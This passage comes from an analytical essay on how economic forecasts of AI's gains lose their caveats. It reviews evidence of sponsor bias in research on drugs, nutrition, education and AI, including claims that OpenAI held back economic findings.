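The IMF published an estimate independent of Microsoft in August 2026. *AI and New Zealand's Productivity Challenge* (Tavares, 2026) models firms' choice between machines and workers much as the IMF had for Britain. In the model, output is 6 to 15 per cent higher after about a decade, depending on whether firms can finance the investment and how widely productivity rises. Microsoft and Accenture's 15 per cent is at the top of that range, and their conservative estimate of 8 per cent is near the bottom.

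Tavares also assumes full employment, although she finds that about 60 per cent of workers are in occupations exposed to AI and that roughly half of those are at risk of displacement. Her independent estimate therefore leaves out any loss from unemployment, as Accenture's central scenario does, but Accenture at least published an alternative that includes it. Tavares states explicitly that her results are illustrative scenarios, not forecasts.

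### Australia's A$115 billion

OpenAI claimed in its 2025 *AI Economic Blueprint for Australia* that AI could add A$115 billion a year to the economy by 2030. This appears to be the top of a range from 2023, when Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, estimated that generative AI could add A$45 billion to A$115 billion a year by then. OpenAI's new policy representative in Australia, Kate Pounder, had previously run the Tech Council.

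In *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* (2025), republished by the University of Sydney, Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, found the evidence for the claim thin. He said OpenAI blamed Australia's lower productivity on too little investment in technology such as AI, without considering differences in industry or regulation. It also described gains at companies such as Canva and Moderna without giving data on their performance. He also said OpenAI overlooked failed AI projects, job losses and the concentration of wealth.

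He objected mainly to the speed. He cited studies that found about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for less than 5 per cent of working hours, and that labour productivity rose by less than 1 per cent. This evidence is less useful for predicting 2030, because people have since started using AI for longer and more complicated work.

The amount itself isn't extreme. A$115 billion is about 4 per cent of Australia's GDP, close to the 4.1 per cent that DSIT's medium scenario gives for Britain in the same year. In August 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, an independent government body, estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion over a decade. This appears to be the extra output in a single year at the end of the decade, since it matches the Commission's estimate of a 4.3 per cent rise in labour productivity. The Commission expects the gain about five years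 later than OpenAI does, so its similar figure doesn't confirm OpenAI's.

### The UK government's £45 billion

The claim that digital technology could save the British public sector £45 billion a year comes from DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025), not from an AI company. The consultancy Bain & Company delivered the review for the government, according to The Stack. DSIT described the amount as "unrealised savings and productivity benefits" from "full potential digitisation" and as 4 to 7 per cent of public spending. £45 billion is 4 per cent of £1,125 billion but 7 per cent of only about £640 billion, so DSIT must have used either a range of savings or more than one measure of spending.

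*Automating 'routine tasks' could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says* (Dunton, 2025) reports that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called the £45 billion a "jackpot". DSIT gave a breakdown only after a member of the House of Lords asked for one. The minister's answer, published on Parallel Parliament as *Electronic Government* (2025), attributes £36 billion to automating routine tasks, £4 billion to moving services online and £6 billion to reducing fraud. DSIT had analysed the Civil Service and scaled the results up to the whole public sector. This is a large extrapolation, because most public employees work outside the Civil Service, in places such as hospitals and schools.

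The estimate also depends on an extreme assumption. DSIT told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it had assumed AI and other software could automate every routine task. According to the technology site Fudzilla, DSIT also assumed they could automate 10 per cent of non-routine tasks. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* describes how Politico used a freedom of information request to find out how much work DSIT considered routine. The share was 62 per cent for administrative assistants and 48 per cent for executive officers, who are slightly more senior. Under both assumptions, software would take over about 66 per cent of an administrative assistant's work (62% + 10% × 38%).

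Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, questioned the figure in evidence to MPs for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Digital centre of Government* (2025). He pointed out that the paragraph containing the £45 billion cited only a briefing on falling public sector productivity, which doesn't explain the number. He thought £45 billion in better services for the same money was more achievable than £45 billion in lower spending, which he said would require large cuts in staff or investment.

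If each public employee cost £45,000 a year (an invented figure), turning the £36 billion from routine tasks into lower spending would mean cutting 800,000 jobs, or about 13 per cent of the six million in the public sector. If the employees stay and use the time to answer letters sooner, the public benefits but the Treasury saves nothing. DSIT's phrase "savings and productivity benefits" covers both outcomes, and the minister said only that a "sizable proportion" would be savings the government could spend elsewhere.

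The figure is also gross, meaning that it doesn't subtract the investment required. The minister said this would be "substantial" and that officials were still working out the amount. It could be large, because the UK government announced alongside the review that more than a quarter of central government's digital systems were outdated, rising to 70 per cent in the worst cases.

The Treasury didn't build its budgets around the estimate. When an MP asked why the £45 billion was missing from the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets, Darren Jones called it a "long-term estimate" in a written answer (*Public Sector*, 2025). Davies calculated that the departments' own efficiency plans added up to £8 billion or £9 billion, about a fifth of the £45 billion. Later that month, Jones acknowledged that the Treasury had "not made a central assessment of AI adoption costs and savings".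 Kanishka Narayan was still quoting the £45 billion in September, according to UK Parliament records.

*Rewiring the state* (2026), published in June by MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, lists the "supposed £45 billion annual productivity saving" under the heading "Hype". The committee argued that such projections damage the government's credibility, "confuse and demoralise civil servants" and encourage people to believe that optimism will be rewarded more than honesty. The estimate may still prove more realistic than it looked in 2025, since AI can now do much more office work, but the government would still have to replace old computer systems and decide how to use the time saved.

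### The Tony Blair Institute's estimate

The Tony Blair Institute's *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State* (2024) gave another large figure for the public sector. It estimated that AI could save about a fifth of public employees' time, which could be worth £10 billion a year by the end of the current Parliament and £34 billion by the end of the next.

The institute used GPT-4 to judge which work tasks AI could speed up, as Public First did for Microsoft. Critics found it absurd to ask a chatbot how useful chatbots are. The method has some value, because a language model can sort thousands of tasks more consistently than a tired researcher, but its ratings need checking with people who do the work. A nurse knows that filling in a form also involves finding the patient's relative in the corridor, which a one-line task description leaves out.

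In other ways the institute was clearer than DSIT. It described its figures as net savings and said that they depend on the government choosing to "reduce the size of the workforce", so a minister reading it can see that the £34 billion comes from employing fewer people.

Larry Ellison, a co-founder of Oracle, has been one of the institute's largest donors through his foundation. Oracle sells databases and cloud computing to governments. The institute also has direct access to officials. In a transcript published by UK Parliament, a former Downing Street official told MPs about running an AI programme for the institute and the Ellison Institute of Technology while advising DSIT one day a week. None of this shows that Ellison influenced the estimate, but readers should know about these ties when ministers quote it.

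### Figures about lost jobs and the cost of regulation

People also repeat alarming figures without their caveats. *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 paper by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47 per cent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers judged 70 occupations by hand, and an algorithm used those judgements to rate 702. "High risk" meant a probability above 70 per cent that computers could do the job, "perhaps" within a decade or two.

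Frey and Osborne said they were not trying to predict how many jobs would actually disappear, but journalists and politicians often repeated their number as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would vanish. It didn't need funding from an AI company to spread this way, because frightening numbers attract readers, much as large gains attract ministers.

The result also depended heavily on treating each occupation as a unit. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, a 2016 OECD paper by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, instead considered the different tasks that individual workers do, and put the share of American jobs at high risk at 9 per cent. Both estimates predate modern language models, and Frey and Osborne's two decades end in 2033, so it is too early to say which was closer.

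The dispute over the EU AI Act began with a 2021 estimate that the proposed law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent. The estimate came from *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, a report by the Center for Data Innovation. This think tank is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, whose supporters include large technology companies.

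Much of the estimate rested on a study for the European Commission, which found that complying with the law could add about 17 per cent to the cost of an AI system. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), who had helped write that study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*. They explained that this figure applied only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements.

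The Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to count as high-risk. If 10 per cent do, and each costs 17 per cent more, the average cost of AI rises by 1.7 per cent. The rise is smaller still if some companies already keep the required records and test their products. The center had applied a figure for some AI systems to all of them, much as someone might apply the time saved on drafting letters to a solicitor's entire week. CEPS had an interest in defending its own work, but it was in the best position to know what its number meant.

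### Why caveats disappear

Most research on lost caveats comes from medicine, where it is easy to compare a claim with the original paper. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) examined 462 press releases from 20 British universities. A third of the releases contained stronger claims about cause and effect than the research supported. Of the news stories based on those releases, 81 per cent also overstated cause and effect, compared with 18 per cent of the stories based on the other releases.

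This suggests that much of the exaggeration starts before journalists are involved, although the study can't prove that the press releases caused it. Microsoft's New Zealand announcement fits that explanation, because the confusion between productivity and its growth rate was already in the headline. The British newspapers that added a caveat to Google's £400 billion figure in July 2023 are a counterexample.

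In *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial, Adams and colleagues (2019) edited real press releases before universities and journals sent them out. More cautious wording did not noticeably reduce news coverage. Business journalists may react differently, but the result gives companies little excuse to leave out a weaker scenario for fear of making the story too dull to print.

Caveats also disappear when experts cite one another. In 1980 a medical journal printed a five-sentence letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who had received opioids. *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung et al., 2017) found 608 later works that cited the letter. About 81 per cent didn't mention that the patients were in hospital, which matters a great deal to a doctor prescribing pills for use at home. MBIE's summary dropped a similar detail about scope when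 it changed "generative AI" to "AI".

Repeated citation can make a guess look like a fact. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced a claim about the cause of a muscle disease through 242 papers. Authors mostly cited papers that supported the claim and neglected those that contradicted it, and some cited a hypothesis as if it were an established result. Each new citation gave later authors another published source to cite for the claim.

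Caveats can disappear without anyone being dishonest. Suppose a study with three caveats is summarised by four people, each working from the previous summary, and each person keeps any given caveat 80 per cent of the time. A single caveat has a 41 per cent chance of reaching the final reader (0.8⁴), and all three have only a 7 per cent chance. Every summary keeps the headline figure because that figure is the reason for writing it. A lost caveat usually returns only if somebody goes back to the original study. MBIE could have done this for its one-page summary by following the link in its own strategy.

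## Does the sponsor affect the findings in other fields?

Readers can recover a study's caveats by going back to the original, but to learn whether the sponsor affected the result, researchers compare sponsored and independent studies of the same question. A systematic difference between the two is called a sponsor effect. Researchers have looked for one in medicine, nutrition, health economics and education, and have mostly found that sponsored studies report results more favorable to the sponsor's product. The difference is usually moderate, and much of it can arise without dishonesty.

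### Drug trials

The largest body of evidence is on drugs and medical devices. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that summarises medical research, combined 75 papers that each compared sponsored studies with others. Together, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. In the table, a ratio of 1 means no difference.

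| | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95 per cent confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on how well the product works favour the sponsor | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

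If half of independent studies found that a product worked well, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 per cent of sponsored ones did. There is too little evidence on harms to draw a conclusion.

In the review, sponsored trials had more favourable results even though they were well run, as companies often point out. They were better than other trials at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment, and no worse at assigning patients at random or following them up. Cochrane therefore concluded that the usual checks on a trial's quality don't detect the bias.

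The companies could also reply that they test better drugs. Cochrane's comparison can't rule this out, because it doesn't hold the drug constant. The economist Oostrom (2024) held it constant in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs with different funders. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of 14 trials that compared it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

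Across 509 published trials, a drug's advantage over the other treatments was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker was involved, which is about half the average advantage of 0.35. Oostrom counted a maker as involved if it funded the trial, employed one of the researchers or appeared in their declared conflicts of interest. The effect rose to 0.25 standard deviations when she compared industry-funded trials only with each other. This is strong evidence that the funder's interests matter, because a drug tends to do better when its own maker pays for the trial than when another company does.

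Oostrom also found that companies do tend to test more effective drugs, as they say, but that they choose weaker competitors to test them against. Comparing trials of the same pair of drugs removes both effects, but it can't remove differences that trial reports don't record, such as how closely doctors monitored patients. Most of the data come from trials of antidepressants, whose benefits are hard to measure. The smaller group of antipsychotic trials showed no statistically significant effect of sponsorship on its own, so the result may not apply to all medicines.

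### Soft drinks, juice and milk

Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007), in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, examined 206 articles about the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk. Two of the researchers classified the conclusions without knowing who had paid for the work, and a third classified the funders without seeing the conclusions. Among experiments on people or human tissue, none of the 16 with only industry funding reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 7 of the 19 (37 per cent) with no industry funding. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) gives these counts.

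Across all types of article, the odds of a favourable conclusion over an unfavourable one were 7.61 times as high with industry funding. The confidence interval runs from 1.27 to 45.73, so the true effect could be small or very large. An odds ratio can also make the difference in proportions seem larger than it is. If half of independent articles were favourable and half unfavourable, odds 7.61 times as high would mean that 88 per cent of sponsored articles were favourable, which is less than twice the share. Lesser and colleagues blurred this distinction by describing industry-funded articles as "four to eight times more likely" to favour the sponsor, which presents a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities.

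A later review found a smaller difference. *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (Chartres et al., 2016) combined eight reports covering 340 studies and calculated a ratio of 1.31 for favourable conclusions, with a confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.72. The interval just includes 1, so the difference is not statistically significant, but the data fit a moderate effect best. The ratio is also close to Cochrane's 1.34 for drugs and devices, so the review is not good evidence that sponsorship has no effect on nutrition research.

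### Cost-effectiveness models

Health economists use models that resemble forecasts of the economic gains from AI. They use these models to estimate how much a health system would pay for the extra health a treatment provides, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health. The economists usually have to combine figures from many sources and project them years ahead.

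Suppose a new drug costs $20,000 more than the old one, and a two-year trial shows it gives patients an extra 0.1 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) each year. If an economist assumes the benefit lasts four years, patients gain 0.4 QALYs at $50,000 per QALY. If the economist assumes six years, they gain 0.6 QALYs at about $33,300 each. The second estimate is a third lower, and the trial was too short to show which is right.

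Industry-sponsored cost-effectiveness analyses tend to report more favourable results than other analyses. Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, examined 8,192 published analyses, of which drug, device or biotechnology companies had wholly or partly funded 2,437. Among treatments that worked better than the alternative but cost more, the cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) was 33 per cent lower in sponsored analyses, after adjusting for disease and study design (confidence interval 26 to 40 per cent). The cost was below $50,000 per QALY, a common threshold for good value, in 78 per cent of sponsored analyses and 65 per cent of the others.

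The difference was clear in analyses based on models, but not statistically significant in those based on data from patients in a single trial. Xie and Zhou suggest that models allow more choice of inputs, and that sponsored studies tended to use inputs that favoured the sponsor's product. This contrast is the most relevant finding for AI forecasts, which also depend on chosen inputs, but it isn't conclusive. Only about a tenth of the analyses were based on trials, which makes a difference among them harder to detect. High quality scores were little safeguard, because sponsored analyses were more likely to receive top scores, and the difference in findings was significant among analyses that scored above 3 out of 7.

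Xie and Zhou couldn't check whether each analysis compared the treatment with a sensible alternative, and they didn't compare analyses of the same treatment. Companies might therefore have paid mostly for analyses of products that really were good value. Research on statins, which lower cholesterol, suggests that this is unlikely to explain everything. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reports that every company-sponsored study in the review found the sponsor's statin to be good value compared with any alternative, including rival statins, but two rival statins can't both be the better buy for the same patients at the same prices.

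*Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis*, a critique of the whole approach, points out that a favourable bias in industry models does not mean independent models are unbiased. The 33 per cent is a gap between two groups of estimates, and the truth could be outside both.

### School programmes and stadiums

Companies that sell reading and maths programmes to schools also pay for evaluations of them. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared these evaluations with independent ones, using a US government archive of research that meets its quality standards. For the same programme, the average effect was 1.7 times as large when the developer had carried out or paid for the study. If independent researchers found that a programme raised test scores by 5 points, the developer's study would typically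 find a rise of 8.5 points.

This compares studies of the same programme, so better products can't explain the difference. The number of programmes is small, though. An earlier version of the research included 96 independent studies and 73 by developers, but only 18 programmes had both kinds, according to The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*. Developers might also train and support teachers more in their own trials. The larger gains would then be real, but a school that bought the programme without the extra help wouldn't get them.

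Stadiums are the closest match in subject, because team owners who want public money often present a consultant's forecast of extra local jobs and spending. Bradbury, Coates and Humphreys (2023), in *Public policy toward professional sports stadiums*, reviewed decades of research and found that stadiums bring little or no measurable economic gain to the places that host them. This is partly because local fans would otherwise have spent much of the money in the town's pubs and cinemas. State and local governments in the United States and Canada have still committed $19 billion to major league venues since 2000.

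The stadium research is weaker evidence of a sponsor effect than the research on drugs or school programmes. It mostly compares promoters' forecasts with what happened later, instead of comparing sponsored and independent forecasts for the same stadium. Overestimates could be common among the stadiums that get built even if consultants were right on average, because cities are more likely to build when the forecast is too high. If a forecast is too low, the city may not build the stadium, so nobody discovers the mistake.

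### How a sponsor can influence research without anyone lying

A sponsor can first influence a study's findings by choosing its question. *Industry-sponsored economic studies in oncology vs studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations* reviewed 150 economic studies of cancer care and found that industry-sponsored studies were 2.56 times as likely to compare only the costs of treatments, assuming the treatments worked equally well. That comparison is useful to a company whose drug is cheaper than its competitors but no more effective.

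Choosing the question can also help a company advertise. The nutrition researcher Marion Nestle (2015) describes how the chocolate maker Mars funded studies of cocoa flavanols, a group of plant chemicals, and assigned an employee to help design the studies and write them up. Mars announced that flavanols "lower blood pressure" and used the results in a full-page newspaper advertisement. The finding could be correct without showing that chocolate bars are healthy.

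Companies also fund research into other causes of the harm their products do. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial distraction". Coca-Cola paid for extensive research on the link between inactivity and obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on the link between asbestos and lung cancer. Both links are real, but the research becomes misleading when there is so much of it that people pay less attention to sugar and cigarettes.

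A company can also influence findings through its choice of researchers. It can fund scientists whose methods already produce results it likes, without interfering in their work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Drug companies funded researchers whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective, and the funding helped those researchers become prominent. Their share of the published research grew without any of them having to change their views.

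Researchers can also get a favourable result by comparing a product with a weak alternative. Oostrom found this in drug trials, and Public First did something similar when it estimated that an Android phone saves its owner £250 compared with having no smartphone.

The outcome researchers measure can matter just as much. An article on the economics website ProMarket describes two trials of the antidepressants sertraline and venlafaxine. Venlafaxine's makers found that it was significantly more effective. Researchers in the trial sponsored by sertraline's maker found no difference in effectiveness, but concluded that sertraline was preferable because its side effects were milder. Someone who cared equally about effectiveness and side effects would need to see both trials.

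Developers of school programmes often write their own tests, which tend to cover what their programmes teach. Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) summarises research on 645 studies, which found effects about twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests. A test made by the experimenters can accurately measure what pupils learned in the programme and still be a poor guide to how well they read.

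Some choices are harder to defend, such as one that reading specialist Timothy Shanahan described at a research conference in 2019, according to The Hechinger Report. In one study, researchers excluded struggling pupils who didn't finish the programme from its results, but kept similar pupils in the comparison group. This makes almost any programme look better. Researchers may disclose the exclusion in the small print, so every statement in their report can be true even though the comparison is unfair.

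Selective publication can have a large effect even if every study is fair. Suppose a company asks five consultancies for honest forecasts, and they estimate gains of £100 billion, £150 billion, £200 billion, £300 billion and £400 billion. The average is £230 billion. If the company publishes only the two highest, readers will see an average of £350 billion.

Oostrom thinks selective publication explains much of the sponsor effect in psychiatric drug trials. Sponsored trials were much more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well, while this mattered less for other trials. She estimated that including the unpublished trials would shrink the effect by 50 to 90 per cent, depending on how many there are, although both figures are very uncertain. Differences in the trial features she could observe, such as dosage and length, explained almost none of it. Wolf and colleagues also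 found some evidence that developers of school programmes leave disappointing results unpublished. Government funders and foundations usually expect a report whatever the outcome, but a company that paid for a study can choose not to release it.

Finally, researchers can describe an ordinary result in favourable words. Cochrane found that conclusions agreed with the results less often in sponsored studies, though only six papers had examined this. Favourable wording can simply change the emphasis, as with sertraline's side effects, but it is false if the conclusion contradicts the results.

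### Do other interests bias research just as much?

Researchers want to publish, win grants and prove their theories right, and some have strong political views. Lesser and colleagues accept this, but argue that such biases tend to cancel out over time, because one scientist can build a career by disproving another's theory. A company's financial interest always pushes in the same direction.

That argument is only partly right, because some other biases also skew results in one direction. In the research on 645 education studies, effects were about twice as large in published articles as in unpublished documents, which suggests that researchers and journals prefer impressive results whoever funds the work. This preference can make a whole field too optimistic, but it doesn't by itself explain why sponsored studies are more optimistic than independent ones.

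Critics of industry have interests too. One of Lesser's co-authors worked for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, which campaigns against sugary drinks. He classified the funders, so it matters that he couldn't see the conclusions. Two of the three economists who reviewed the stadium research, Coates and Humphreys, had earlier written a report criticizing a proposed stadium deal in Washington, D.C. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, commissioned that report, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. Their conclusion matches the wider research, so there is little reason to think the commission changed it, but a report commissioned by Cato deserves the same scrutiny as one commissioned by a team owner.

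### How far does this apply to economic forecasts?

Sponsors have more room to influence forecasts than drug trials. Trials of antidepressants use standard measures of depression, and many journals require researchers to register a trial in advance. A consultancy forecasting AI's effect on GDP can choose the tasks, the adoption rate, the baseline and the year. Outsiders also don't know how many forecasts a company commissioned but never released.

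Small choices also compound because the basic formula multiplies its inputs. If an analyst picks a share of exposed work, a time saving and an adoption rate that are each 15 per cent higher than a neutral colleague would choose, the total gain is 52 per cent higher (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.52). Each choice could be easy to defend, and the analyst might not notice a pattern.

The finding that sponsored cost-effectiveness ratios are a third lower does not justify subtracting a third from Google's £400 billion. It is an average for a different kind of calculation, and an individual sponsored study may be too high, too low or about right. The AI forecasts also differ by much more than sponsorship usually explains. The £400 billion is more than three times DSIT's central estimate, whereas developers' evaluations of school programmes found effects 1.7 times as large as independent evaluations did.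 Independent economists' estimates of AI's contribution to yearly productivity growth range from 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. With so much disagreement, a sponsor effect of the size found in medicine or education would be very hard to detect by comparing a handful of headline figures.

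## Does the sponsor affect the findings about AI?

Nobody has shown that sponsorship systematically changes findings about AI, but few researchers have tested it. Most researchers who study sponsorship have done the easier work of counting papers with company ties and recording which subjects those papers cover. Detecting an effect on findings would require comparing sponsored and independent studies of the same question, as researchers have done for medicines. Trials of AI's effect on productivity come closest to allowing this comparison, and their results seem to depend more on the task, the AI model and how researchers measured the outcome than on who paid.

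### How common are company ties?

In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) collected 58,687 papers from the main archive of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that produced chatbots. They sorted the authors' employers into companies and other organisations. About 28 per cent of the papers had at least one author at a company. That share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36 per cent in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Most papers with a company author were collaborations with universities, and 2.7 per cent of all papers came entirely from companies.

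Bosten and Kleinberg count each of these papers as having a conflict of interest, which by their definition exists even if the author's judgement is sound. They don't regard such conflicts as a problem in themselves, and they didn't check whether company papers reach different conclusions. Their evidence for bias comes from other fields, including nutrition research by Lesser and colleagues, who confused odds with probabilities. Bosten and Kleinberg repeat that error.

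Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined the funding acknowledged in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded less than 2 per cent of the papers in 2015, 11 per cent in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022. In language processing, the average for 2018 to 2022 was 11 per cent, while Bosten and Kleinberg found a company author on more than a quarter of papers in those years. Both figures can be right, because a Google employee who writes a paper as part of the job may have no grant to acknowledge.

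Papers with company funding are also more likely to be highly cited. Between 2018 and 2022, 12 per cent of them were, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of papers with none. That could be because companies' money buys influence, or because companies have more computing power and hire excellent researchers. Citation counts don't show which explanation is correct, or whether a paper is right.

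The most thorough search for company ties covers research on social media, where Meta, Google and Microsoft run platforms alongside their AI businesses. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from them, or written papers with their employees. They counted only ties within the period covered by the journal's disclosure rules, which is the previous three to five years.

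They found such a tie for 49 per cent of the papers, but it was visible in the paper itself for only 20 per cent. Among the 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a tie. Anyone who used disclosure statements to separate sponsored from independent research would therefore misclassify many papers.

The definition is broad enough that a paper counts as tied if one of its ten authors wrote something with a Microsoft employee three years earlier, even on an unrelated subject. But the search probably missed a lot of funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of the journals' academic editors and found that only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in public records.

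Industry ties are also more common among prominent researchers. Only 21 per cent of the 1,210 authors had a tie, but almost everyone who had written six or more of these papers did, as did about a third of the academic editors. This makes a fair comparison harder, because researchers without ties may differ from those with them in experience, data and reputation as well as in funding.

### Do companies study different subjects?

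Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the papers into five subjects. Company ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks. They were more common in research on why people share misinformation, and less common in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. Companies that preferred to study their users' mistakes instead of their own designs would produce this pattern. But the researchers say they can't show that funding changed what anyone studied, and a company might support people who already studied the subject.

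In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, they identified 1,178 about safety and reliability. The companies increasingly focused on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release. They gave less attention to bias and other problems that appear once people use the product. Strauss and colleagues also found large gaps in research on AI in healthcare and finance, persuasive and addictive features, and copyright.

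Some of this has an innocent reason, since only the developer can test a model before release. But the developer also has the best records of what happens afterwards, so outsiders can't easily do the missing research. Strauss and two of his co-authors belong to a project that calls for AI companies to disclose more, and their paper recommends the same thing.

The choice of what to study can mislead people even when every result is correct. Suppose researchers publish 100 accurate studies of chatbots in schools. Companies pay for 60, of which 50 measure how much time teachers save and 10 measure what pupils learn. The other 40 are split evenly between the two topics. An education minister who reads all of them sees 70 studies about time and 30 about learning. Checking the results for errors would find nothing wrong, and neither would comparing the sponsored studies of teachers' time with the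 independent ones.

The four studies of the literature show that company money and staff are common in AI research, and they give some evidence that both go to particular subjects. None of them tested whether a company tie changes the answer to a given question.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economists

The most serious allegation about AI companies' economic research is that OpenAI became more reluctant to release findings about AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs. The magazine WIRED reported this in December 2025, citing four unnamed sources. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham had resigned in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED's sources said that at least one other member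 of his team had left.

According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a former political adviser known for damage control. It isn't unusual for a company's economists to work close to its lobbyists, but university departments don't have that arrangement.

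OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team looked at disruption as well as benefits. After Cunningham's departure, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had written in reply to staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that it was "not just a research institution" and people expected it to take responsibility for what AI does. Kwon's answer is compatible with honest research, but it also suggests that the company's wider interests affect how it handles the results.

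Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, had made a milder complaint a year earlier. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that so many people reviewed the company's publications that it was hard for him to publish on everything he cared about. Fortune (2024) reported that his team's economic researchers would then move to Chatterji. It also noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticised the board member Helen Toner for co-writing a paper that was implicitly critical of the company.

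Cunningham and Brundage described their own experience and had already decided to leave, so neither had much to gain from pleasing OpenAI. The four anonymous sources are harder to assess because readers don't know what they saw. Nobody has published a study that OpenAI held back, and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo reports a claim that anyone altered a number. The allegation is of selective publication, which can still badly bias a body of research, as it seems to have done in psychiatric drug trials.

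Critics' retellings can lose caveats just as sponsors' do. According to a staffer cited in WIRED's headline, OpenAI's research was "drifting into AI advocacy". CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) is a much stronger headline.

### What has OpenAI published since?

OpenAI published a report on threatened jobs four months after the WIRED story. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) sorts 921 American occupations, with about 148 million jobs, into four groups. The first group, with 18 per cent of jobs, faces a relatively high risk of automation in the near future. The second, with 24 per cent, may decline as AI changes the work, although people will still have to do part of it. Another 12 per cent of jobs could grow, and 46 per cent should see less immediate change. The first two groups contain about 62 million jobs, which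 shows that OpenAI is willing to publish alarming numbers.

However, Richmond states that the categories are "not job-loss forecasts", and he doesn't estimate how many jobs will be lost. The caveat is reasonable, but without an estimate nobody will be able to tell in 2028 whether the report was right.

Richmond starts from the usual ratings of which tasks AI can speed up, then asks whether the job needs a human and how much demand would grow if the service became cheaper. He had OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.4, answer both questions. The estimate of demand can determine whether an occupation appears to shrink or grow. Suppose AI lets each worker produce 25 per cent more, and the price falls by 20 per cent as a result. If customers then buy 10 per cent more, the occupation needs 12 per cent fewer workers (1.10 ÷ 1.25 = 0.88). If they buy 30 per cent more, it needs 4 per cent more workers.

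Richmond calls the model's answers rough indicators and says they are largely consistent with published research. But in one of his comparisons, economists who studied teachers in Wisconsin estimated that a 10 per cent fall in cost would raise demand for them by about 7 per cent, while GPT-5.4's estimates for teachers were between 3 and 4.5 per cent.

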